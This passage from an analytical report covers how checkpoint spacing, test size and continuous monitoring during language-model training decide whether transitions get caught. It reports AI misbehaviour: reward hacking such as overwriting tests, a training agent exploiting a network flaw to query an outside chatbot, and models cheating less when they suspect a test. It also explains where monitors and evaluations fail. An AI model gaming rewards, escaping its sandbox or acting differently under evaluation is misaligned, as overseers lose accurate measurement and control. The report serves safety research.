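- every 100 million from 100 million to 1 billion

Each gap is between 11% and 100% of the training before it. This spacing works well when nobody knows whether a change will start after a million tokens or after 500 million, because both parts of the run get a similar number of checkpoints. It works badly for a short change late in training, because the last gaps are about 6,100 steps long with batches of 16,384 tokens.

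### A jump between two distant checkpoints

Xu looked at about ten checkpoints of each model (eight for OLMoE) and followed two kinds of attention head, induction heads and attention sinks. An attention sink puts much of its weight on the first token of a text, whatever that token is. A head has to put its weight somewhere even when there is nothing useful to copy, and the first token often receives it.

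The test used 2,000 sequences of random tokens. In each sequence, one token appeared twice, and the model was supposed to predict the token that had followed it the first time. Xu counted a head as a sink if it gave the first token in the sequence at least 30 times as much weight as it gave other positions on average, and as an induction head if it gave the token after the repeated token's first occurrence at least 50 times as much.

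In OLMo 1B, 19 of the 256 heads (7%) were sinks after 117 billion tokens, and 180 (70%) were sinks after 264 billion. Xu calls this a sharp phase transition and contrasts it with gradual increases in the other two models.

The evidence for that contrast is weak. The two OLMo checkpoints, from steps 56,000 and 126,000, are 70,000 steps apart. Xu describes them as adjacent published checkpoints, but also says that the study used a selection of checkpoints. If this version of OLMo followed the usual 1,000-step spacing, another 69 published checkpoints lie between them. Xu accepts that the change could be sharper or smoother on a different set of checkpoints. Testing more of the existing checkpoints could show whether it is, without any new training.

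The published percentages do put limits on how wide each transition was. For each model, the table below takes the final share of sinks as the total change and shows when the share passed 10% and 90% of that total:

| Model | Final share of sinks | Passed 10% of the change | Passed 90% of the change | Possible width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 57.8% | 1.1–6.3 billion tokens | 80–300 billion | 73–299 billion |
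| OLMo 1B | 80.9% | 117–264 billion | 264–1,350 billion | Up to 1,233 billion |
| OLMoE | 75.8% | 20–41 billion | 419–838 billion | 378–818 billion |

OLMo's transition could have been almost instantaneous, or it could have taken more tokens than OLMoE's. A shorter transition is more likely, because OLMo had already completed 87% of the change by 264 billion tokens. But OLMoE, whose change was supposedly gradual, also had a fast stretch. Between 20 and 104 billion tokens, its share of sinks rose from 3.5% to 42.2%, or 0.46 percentage points per billion tokens, compared with an average of 0.43 for OLMo's jump.

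The jump may also combine several smaller ones. At 117 billion tokens, all of OLMo's sinks were in three neighbouring layers, and at 264 billion they were in every layer except the first two. If each layer changed quickly but at a different time, the total would have risen in steps, but two checkpoints are too few to show this.

### One transition or two

In Pythia 1B, induction heads and attention sinks seem to form together. Xu found neither at step 512, but at step 3,000 found at least five induction heads and 14 sinks among the 128 heads. Xu warns that these may be two separate transitions, and that telling them apart would require checkpoints between those steps. Pythia has two such checkpoints, at steps 1,000 and 2,000.

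Xu also tested the model at step 1,000, to check how much the scores vary by chance. The strongest head had an induction score of 125, well above the threshold of 50, so at least one induction head formed between steps 512 and 1,000. Someone using only the main series, which skips step 1,000, would date the head to step 3,000 (6.3 billion tokens) instead of step 1,000 at the latest (2.1 billion). Xu does not report the number of sinks at step 1,000, so they could have appeared along with the induction head or as late as step 3,000.

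The same wide spacing makes an early warning sign of induction heads hard to assess. For each head, Xu calculated a "participation ratio", roughly the number of independent directions in which the head's output varies. In the head that became Pythia's strongest induction head, this ratio rose from 2.6 at step 64 to 27 at step 256. The head's induction score was only 3.9 at step 512 but had reached 172 by step 3,000. Xu describes this as a 12-fold lead in tokens, from 0.54 to 6.3 billion. Each change could have happened at any point between two sampled checkpoints, so the real lead could be anywhere from 2-fold to 47-fold. The participation ratio also rises in heads that specialise in other things, so a rise does not specifically signal an induction head.

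Checkpoints from the middle of training also show structures that the finished model no longer has. In all three models, about a third of the heads in either the first or the final set of induction heads were in both. OLMoE's two strongest induction heads at its first checkpoint had scores above 150, but both had fallen to 3 or less by the end of training. One of them had taken on a different role in the same circuit, finding the earlier occurrence of the current token. Disabling it in the finished model still lowered accuracy on the test by 3.1 percentage points. Xu had one training run of each model, so different heads might change roles in another run.

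### Changes seen at a single checkpoint

Other changes begin and end within Pythia's 1,000-step spacing. In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) looked for sudden changes without choosing in advance which ability to test. At each checkpoint, they had the model continue each prompt in a set 1,536 times. They then measured how easily an ideal observer could tell from the text which of two neighbouring checkpoints had produced it.

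The observer knows how likely each checkpoint is to produce any given text. If a text is three times as likely under checkpoint A as under checkpoint B, the observer gives A a probability of 75%. The score is

score = average of (2p − 1)

where p is the probability that the observer gives to the checkpoint that really wrote the text. Two identical models score 0, and two that never produce the same text score 1.

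With very short prompts, such as a single "I" or "?", the score peaked near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. At each peak, the model's output changed greatly at one checkpoint, then nearly returned to its earlier form at the next. Arnold and colleagues confirmed this by comparing the checkpoints just before and after the changed one. They don't know the cause, though some layers' weights changed quickly at around the same times.

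Each of these episodes lasted less than 2,000 steps, the distance between the normal checkpoints on either side of it, and could have lasted just one step. If similar episodes happened entirely between two saved checkpoints, the published files don't show them. Even the episodes that were saved largely cancelled out when Arnold and colleagues compared the average of six checkpoints with the average of the next six. That comparison was useful for finding lasting changes, but a safety tester might also care about short ones.

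How often this kind of test can be run depends more on the spacing of saved checkpoints than on the computing time it takes. With 27 prompts and ten new tokens per answer, the model generates about 415,000 tokens at each checkpoint, a fifth of what it processes in a single training step. Generating is slower per token than processing, but the test still takes very little computing time compared with the 1,000 training steps between checkpoints.

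### Shorter runs with shorter intervals

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the experiments above lasted hundreds of steps, and researchers tested the models at much shorter intervals. Park and colleagues tested every two steps, Lyu and colleagues every ten, and Yang and colleagues every 20. But the last two intervals each cover about 3% of training, compared with 0.7% for Pythia's.

LoRA makes frequent saving easier because each checkpoint can leave out the original model's weights. That helps explain how Park and colleagues could save so often.

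In reinforcement learning, saved rollouts can only partly fill the gaps between checkpoints. If a hack takes 40 steps to spread and checkpoints are saved every 50 steps, at most one checkpoint, and possibly none, will come from the middle of the change. Without one, the developer can't study what was happening inside the model at that point or ask that version of it new questions.

### OpenAI's old rule: a test at every doubling

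OpenAI doesn't publish checkpoints of its frontier models, so outsiders depend on its own descriptions of when it tests them. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes the company's first framework for dangerous capabilities, from 2023, as promising to test frontier models "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs". Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as extra computing power. According to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a commentary on the same plan, OpenAI would test versions it had fine-tuned to bring out dangerous abilities, both with and without safeguards.

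That rule would have left long gaps late in training. In a run of 100,000 steps that each use the same amount of compute, tests at each doubling could fall at steps 12,500, 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000, with half of the run between the last two. Reinforcement learning after pretraining would trigger another test only if it used as much effective compute as everything before it. OpenAI was free to test more often than the rule required.

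OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 replaced the doubling rule with two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches the "Critical" level while under development needs them during development as well, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

OpenAI can apply the second requirement only if it tests models before they are finished, and it evidently does. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. In 2024, OpenAI also gave outside testers snapshots of the o1 series from different stages of training over about six weeks. Neither case shows that OpenAI tests at regular intervals.

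### Current triggers: deployment and elapsed time

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes how the company complies with California law and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. It requires evaluations before deployment but says only that risk assessment "may" take place at other points in a model's life, including during development. Its rules for assessing risk set no interval between assessments in steps, compute or time.

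The framework divides the evaluations into two groups. OpenAI first runs tests that can be done at scale and give a rough indication of danger. To judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI also considers slower evidence, such as attempts by human experts to provoke harmful behaviour and costly tests by outside organisations. Only the first group could in principle be run on many intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of capability tests as a lower limit on what the model can do, because better prompting or tools may bring out more.

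Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that, under European rules, OpenAI must consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes what the model can do. A developer could meet these reporting deadlines without testing any checkpoint from the middle of a training run.

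A newer document, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* of 18 November 2026, organises the safeguards around three stages: research, use by staff and public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, summarises the tests at each stage:

| Point in development | Tests |
|---|---|
| During training | How easy the model is to monitor, for example whether its written reasoning reveals an intention to cheat |
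| Before staff use it outside the isolated research systems | Alignment and ease of monitoring, including tests for getting around security restrictions and replays of real coding sessions |
| Before public release | More alignment and safety tests, automated attacks and, for the most capable models, tests by outside organisations |

A safety review also has to approve each move to the next stage. The timing of these reviews depends on what OpenAI wants to do with a model, so thousands of training steps could pass between two of them, or very few. Under this schedule, alignment tests come before the model gets access to the company's source code and internal messages, but a bad habit could have formed much earlier. In the research stage, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm.

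In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It described full safety cases, which are thorough arguments based on evidence, as an aspiration and said that the framework for them was still in progress.

### Monitoring at every token

OpenAI now monitors some training runs continuously between evaluations. Its August document describes detectors that check the model's internal activity at every token it generates. Suspicious activity is passed to slower automated investigators, which check the model's actions and reasoning for signs of problems such as data theft or attempts to disable safeguards. OpenAI requires the system during reinforcement learning with tools for any model at least as capable as one called Sol. It estimates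 that the system adds roughly 20% to the computation used by the activity it covers.

This monitoring removes the gap between measurements for the behaviours on its list. Detecting emergent misalignment still requires tests on questions from outside the training tasks. Detectors based on internal activity could also become less accurate as training changes the model, as would have happened to a detector that tracked only OLMoE's first induction heads.

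The time between an alarm and a response also matters. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the job. If a training step took five minutes, the model could receive 30 more updates in that time. Some of the coding hacks above may have spread in 30 updates or fewer. OpenAI can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, so most of the remaining delay would come from deciding to give the order.

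Testing more often also doesn't help if the tests measure the wrong things. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on a task for a long time. After OpenAI gave some staff access to it, the model failed in ways that the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from those failures before restoring it. A developer that has saved earlier checkpoints could run such new tests on them to find out when the problem began.

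## Whether a transition can fall between measurements

The chance of seeing a transition partway through depends mainly on its width divided by the interval between tests. The table compares widths and intervals for the main cases so far. An asterisk marks a width estimated from a fitted curve or a published graph, and "up to" marks an upper limit.

| Transition | Delay | Width | Share of the run | Usual interval | Width ÷ interval |
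|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads in full-scale language models | 2.5 billion tokens | Up to 2.5 billion tokens | Up to 1% | 2.1 billion tokens | Up to 1.2 |
| Syntactic attention in BERT | About 20,000 steps | About 5,000 steps* | 0.5% | 1,000 steps | 5 |
| Brief changes in Pythia's output | 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 steps | Under 2,000 steps | Under 1.4% | 1,000 steps | Under 2 |
| Grokking on modular addition | 9,400 steps | Up to 4,600 steps | Up to 33% | 200 steps | Up to 23 |
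| Spread of the word "midnight" | 8–12 steps | 12–19 steps* | 12–19% | 20 steps | 0.6–1 |
| Overwriting the tests, Qwen3-4B | 80–100 steps | 15–60 steps* | 8–30% | 20 steps | 0.8–3 |
| Biased judge, particular words | 91 steps | 44 steps* | Not reported | 20 steps | 2.2 |
| Biased judge, three-part layout | 301 steps | Over 1,000 steps* | Not reported | 20 steps | Over 50 |
| Harmful answers after medical fine-tuning | 14–16 steps | About 5 steps* | 1% | 10 steps | 0.5 |

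The intervals are typical of each kind of training. The pretraining interval comes from Pythia's published checkpoints, the grokking interval from the 200-step resolution of some records, the reinforcement learning interval from Yang and colleagues' tests, and the fine-tuning interval from Nghiem and colleagues' tests. In the coding and judge rows, the delay is the published onset, which comes slightly after the climb begins.

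The ratio can change a lot depending on whether checkpoint intervals are matched in steps or in tokens. A BERT step covered a sixteenth as many tokens as a Pythia step. If developers had saved BERT checkpoints as many tokens apart as Pythia's, the interval would have been 16,000 steps and the ratio 0.3 instead of 5.

### The chance that no checkpoint lands inside

Let w be the width of a transition and d the spacing of the checkpoints, both in steps. If the transition is equally likely to start anywhere between two checkpoints, the wait for the next checkpoint is equally likely to be any length from 0 to d. A checkpoint lands inside the transition if that wait is shorter than w. Therefore

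chance of no checkpoint inside = 1 − w/d if w is less than d, and 0 otherwise

For three of the widths above, this gives:

| Width | Every 10 steps | Every 20 steps | Every 50 steps | Every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps (harmful answers) | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| 20 steps (a keyword) | 0% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| 44 steps (a biased judge) | 0% | 0% | 12% | 56% |

The length of the coding hack's climb is uncertain. With checkpoints every 50 steps, the chance of missing the climb is 70% if it takes 15 steps and zero if it takes 60. If every length from 15 to 60 steps is equally likely, the average chance is 27%.

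With only one checkpoint inside a transition, a developer sees a single intermediate stage and learns little about the shape of the change. To be sure of getting k checkpoints inside a transition that lasts w steps, the developer needs to save one at least every w/k steps. For example, getting three checkpoints during a 20-step climb requires saving one at least every six steps.

A run may also contain several transitions. If it has five unrelated ones, each 20 steps wide, and the developer saves every 50 steps, the chance that at least one falls entirely between checkpoints is 1 − 0.4^5, or 99%.

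These figures count only the change between 10% and 90%. An S-shaped curve that covers this range in 20 steps takes 42 steps to go from 1% to 99%. With measurements 50 steps apart, a test sensitive enough to detect the behaviour at 1% would therefore cut the chance of missing every intermediate stage from 60% to 16%.

Some schedules save at every doubling of the step or token count. The expected number of checkpoints inside a transition is then

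log2(end / start)

A doubling schedule places an expected log2(2), or exactly one, checkpoint in the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in which induction heads form. If a transition ends before the step count has doubled, the expected number is below one and equals the chance that a checkpoint falls within the transition. For a 20-step transition, that chance is 26% if it starts at step 100 and 0.3% if it starts at step 10,000. Doubling schedules suit changes whose width grows in proportion to their delay, but in the keyword experiment the delay was much longer for rare words and the width did not grow comparably.

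### How many answers each test needs

A test at the right step can still miss a rare behaviour. If a model shows the behaviour in a fraction p of its answers, a test with n independent answers has this chance of including at least one example:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once requires about 3/p answers, where p is the behaviour's frequency. That is about 300 answers for a frequency of 1% and about 3,000 for 0.1%.

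Larger tests also give earlier warning. A test with 30 answers has a 95% chance of showing the behaviour at least once only when its frequency is about 10%, while a test with 300 answers has that chance at 1%. At the growth rate of "midnight", a behaviour takes about ten steps to go from 1% to 10%, so the larger test gives about ten more steps of warning, which is half the width of that transition.

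A fixed number of test answers is more likely to catch a temporary behaviour if the answers are spread over many small tests. Suppose a developer collects 3,000 test answers during a 1,000-step run, and the model gives harmful answers 1% of the time for just 20 steps. Ten evenly spaced tests of 300 answers have only a 20% chance of including a test within those 20 steps, so the chance of seeing a harmful answer is 19%. With a hundred tests of 30 answers, two tests fall within the 20 steps, and their 60 answers raise the chance to 45%.

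However, a single flagged answer is weak evidence of a change. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it will flag about three in every 300 answers from a model that hasn't changed. The developer then has to look for a rise above that rate, which requires more answers.

### Five outcomes of sparse testing

In the mildest case, the tests miss the intermediate stages but still show the result. If a 20-step transition falls entirely between tests 50 steps apart, the next test comes at most 30 steps after it ends, and 15 steps after on average.

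Tests can miss a temporary behaviour entirely. The formula for the chance of a miss still applies, with w as the number of steps the behaviour is visible. The formula also helps to interpret the brief changes in Pythia's output. Arnold and colleagues found three, each at a single checkpoint, with checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. If such changes typically lasted ten steps, only one in a hundred would coincide with a checkpoint, so three sightings would suggest about 300 such changes in the run. More probably, the changes lasted hundreds of steps or the saved files were faulty.

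A network can also gain an ability and lose it later in training. Barez and colleagues describe small artificial tasks in which a network learns to use examples in its prompt, then loses this ability and relies on what it has stored in its weights. The training loss keeps falling throughout, so someone who looked only at the loss and the finished network would not know that the network once had the ability.

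Closer checkpoints later in a run don't help date changes that finish before the first checkpoint. Xu dates OLMoE's induction heads to its first published checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, and the point at which half the heads were attention sinks to 419 billion tokens, a 21-fold gap. But the share of sinks could have passed 50% soon after the previous checkpoint, at 104 billion tokens, so the true gap could be as small as fivefold. These checkpoints can't be used to set an upper limit on the gap, because the induction heads could have formed long before 20 billion tokens.

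A developer may also have a checkpoint from the right time but run the wrong test on it, since misalignment rates in Golechha and colleagues' runs differed widely between tests. Average loss is an especially poor test because, as Barez and colleagues note, most transitions are too small to produce a visible bump in it. One explanation they cite is that a model learns many separate skills, each perhaps abruptly, at times that depend on how often each skill is needed in the training data. Many small drops in loss at different times add up to a curve that looks smooth.

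The last possibility is that the model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't by itself make the test invalid, since the model might behave the same way without it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the model showed internal signs of treating the situation as a test, and a judge linked those signs to a specific choice it made. The figure for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema points out that Anthropic gave little indication of how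 much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured such an effect for a related model, Claude Fable 5.2. In a task designed to tempt models to cheat, it took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The comparison covers only one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

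A model could develop this sensitivity to being tested partway through training. Its measured misbehaviour would then fall even if its behaviour outside tests stayed the same, and more frequent testing would only show more precisely when the fall happened. Tests on checkpoints from before the change could reflect the model's behaviour outside tests more accurately than tests on the finished model.

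### Abruptness and the choice of metric

A well-known objection is that many abrupt changes exist only in the scores. It began with a debate about model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that smooth improvement can look like such a jump if the metric distorts progress, the test has too few questions, or the comparison includes too few large models.

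In the GPT-3 family, four-digit addition seemed to appear suddenly when answers had to be completely correct. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same answers by how many tokens were wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they added more test questions, even the smaller models scored above chance on the original metric. The family had only four sizes, with a 26-fold gap between the largest two, so comparing those two is much like comparing two distant checkpoints. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple choice.

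This is strong evidence about those abilities, but it comes from comparing finished models of different sizes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints from during training on two sets of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. Besides accuracy, it used the probability that the model gave to the correct answer and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% has a Brier score of

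0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

and a perfect model scores 0. All three measures began to improve once the pretraining loss fell below about the same level.

Schaeffer and colleagues had also used the Brier score, which made the apparent jumps in another model family, LaMDA, disappear. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because they concern different tasks and one compares model sizes while the other compares levels of loss. Neither shows how many training steps a change takes. Loss falls slowly late in pretraining, so a bend that looks sharp when plotted against loss could span many thousands of steps.

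*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* replies differently, by reporting that several continuous statistics of a model's output changed at the same time. A distorted metric can't easily explain this, because each statistic would have to distort progress at the same step.

The objection is partly good news for someone choosing tests, because a continuous metric can make intermediate stages visible without extra checkpoints. In the invented example of a ten-token answer, the whole-answer score took 195 steps to rise and single-token accuracy took 800. Tests every 500 steps would have a 61% chance of missing the first rise and no chance of missing the second.

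It helps less with reward hacking. The share of stories containing "midnight" isn't a distorted score, because each story counts equally. A tester could instead plot the log-odds the model assigns to the word, which might rise steadily from the first steps. But the tester would have to know which word to look for.

### Why averages hide jumps

As in the coding experiments, averaging several runs can make a sudden change look gradual. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of random starting points to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that did well on the longer numbers and one that did poorly. As model size increased, the most common result jumped from poor to good, while the average rose more smoothly because the share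 of successful runs was growing.

The two groups also appeared with a continuous score, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer. Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They made 80 copies of the model, reset the last attention layer and output layer of each to different random values, and trained each copy on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near 0% because they never learned the answer format. At 10%, some copies still scored near 0%, while others reached at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or higher.

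These experiments vary the size of the model and the data, but averaging has the same effect on curves over training steps. In the coding runs, the onset came near step 100, with an estimated standard deviation of about 44 steps. If each run had a 20-step climb, the average curve would take about 115 steps to climb. Checkpoints every 100 steps would miss the climb in 80% of runs, but a developer who relied on the average curve would expect them always to catch it. Papers should therefore report widths measured in individual runs, and average those widths instead of the curves.

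### Reading every rollout

A developer who reads every rollout in reinforcement learning observes the model at every training step. With 256 answers per step, a behaviour that occurs in 1% of answers would appear two or three times per step on average. Each of the 200-step coding runs produced 51,200 answers, totalling at most about 79 million tokens, which another language model could read. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) lists monitoring of training data among its evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, along with deliberate attempts to find what the monitoring misses (red-teaming).

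False alarms limit how early a monitor can notice a rare hack. Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. A monitor that wrongly flagged 0.1% of honest answers would produce slightly more false alarms than true ones at that stage. The hack would stand out only after it became several times more common.

Monitoring also depends on whether the agent's output can be interpreted. Monitors of AI agents commonly use both the agent's actions and its written reasoning, and AISI's tests indicate that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. A hack that leaves no trace in the reasoning, as in some of Golechha and colleagues' runs, is harder to detect.

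Developers also can't detect emergent misalignment from rollouts, because it appears only outside the training tasks. They could partly make up for this by asking the model three questions unrelated to those tasks at each step, for a total of 300 answers over 100 steps.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* proposes another extra test, which is to place easily hackable problems, called canaries, in the evaluation set. A model that starts to exploit them may have started exploiting the training tasks too. EleutherAI leaves open how well canaries work, and its first attempts to produce hacking through reinforcement learning failed. Canaries could also become less useful with newer models. In peralice's task, which was a similar trap, Fable 5.2 cheated much less after a one-line hint that someone was measuring its behaviour.

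### Saving when a signal moves

A developer can avoid keeping every checkpoint by saving more often once a measurement that takes little compute starts to change. If saving begins only then, the record lacks the start of the transition. To avoid this, the program can hold the weights from the last 30 steps in temporary storage, overwrite the oldest copy at each step, and save all the copies permanently when the measurement starts to change.

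For a hack growing as fast as "midnight", an alarm at 10% of rollouts would be early enough. Thirty steps earlier, the hack would have appeared in only about one rollout in 9,000, so the stored copies would cover almost all of its early growth. Thirty copies take up 720 gigabytes for a model with 12 billion weights and 60 terabytes for one with a trillion. Sixty terabytes is a lot to rewrite continuously, but not much to keep for a few alarms.

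A signal that comes too late to prevent a hack can still be used to decide when to save a checkpoint. In Prime Intellect's experiments, the variance of the hidden bonus peaked about halfway through the climb, so a checkpoint saved then would capture the model mid-transition. A developer who doesn't know about the hack can't measure this variance, but Prime Intellect also suggests checking for hidden rewards when performance on the intended task suddenly falls. That requires only a separate score for the task that doesn't share the reward's flaw.

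More general signals are less accurate. Barez and colleagues describe a model that predicts future reward hacking from three measurements: how uncertain the reward model is, how far the trained model has drifted, and how varied its outputs are. Given one case that led to hacking and one that did not, it would rank them correctly about 82% of the time. That is too unreliable to justify stopping an expensive run at every alarm, but it could be good enough for deciding when to save a checkpoint, because a false alarm only uses some storage.

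Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, hopes that developers will be able to detect precursors of unsafe behaviour during training and intervene before it forms. Saving a checkpoint when a signal changes is a more modest goal, since nobody has to know what the change will lead to, but the signal must still change before or during the transition. Beigi and colleagues' questions about flawed tests gave a signal about 40 steps ahead, but they depended on example hacks. Nghiem and colleagues' internal measure of misalignment changed less than one step ahead on average. Thirty stored copies would make up for such a short lead if the developer computed the measure at every step, but not if they computed it only every 50 steps.

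### Replaying from the last checkpoint

If the developer sees that the model changed between two checkpoints, they can load the earlier one and train through the same interval again, saving every few steps. For one of Pythia's 1,000-step intervals, this would repeat about 0.7% of the original training. The developer can then run any test on the new checkpoints, including tests for behaviour that never appears on the training tasks.

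Making the second run match the first is difficult. An exact repeat needs the optimiser's state, the same examples in the same order and the same random numbers. Even then, large computations on many chips can round numbers differently between runs. In reinforcement learning, small differences can change which answers the model writes, and those answers determine the next update. A developer who saved the answers from the first run can reduce this problem by training on them again.

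Barez and colleagues describe experiments that show how much such differences matter. Researchers start several runs from the same checkpoint, change only the random noise in training, and check whether the loss stays low along a straight line between the final sets of weights. Runs that split early in training may end up in separate low-loss regions with higher loss between them, but runs that split later tend to end up in the same region. A replay of a late interval is therefore more likely to resemble the original, though Barez and colleagues caution that two models in the same region can still work differently internally.

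A replay is also more reliable if it starts shortly before the transition. When a hack appears in only one answer in 1,000, chance strongly affects when training first reinforces it, and the onset may come dozens of steps earlier or later. Once it appears in 5% of answers, each batch of 256 contains about 13 examples, so its growth should be much more regular. Misalignment may be harder to reproduce. Yudelson and Ivanov note that its rates varied widely between random seeds in Golechha and colleagues' experiments, so a replay might not produce it at all. Several replays from the same checkpoint would show how often the change happens and how much its width varies, even if none matches the original exactly.

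Replaying also requires a reason to choose a particular interval. If a behaviour appeared and vanished between two checkpoints, both checkpoints may look normal, and replaying every interval would mean repeating the whole run.
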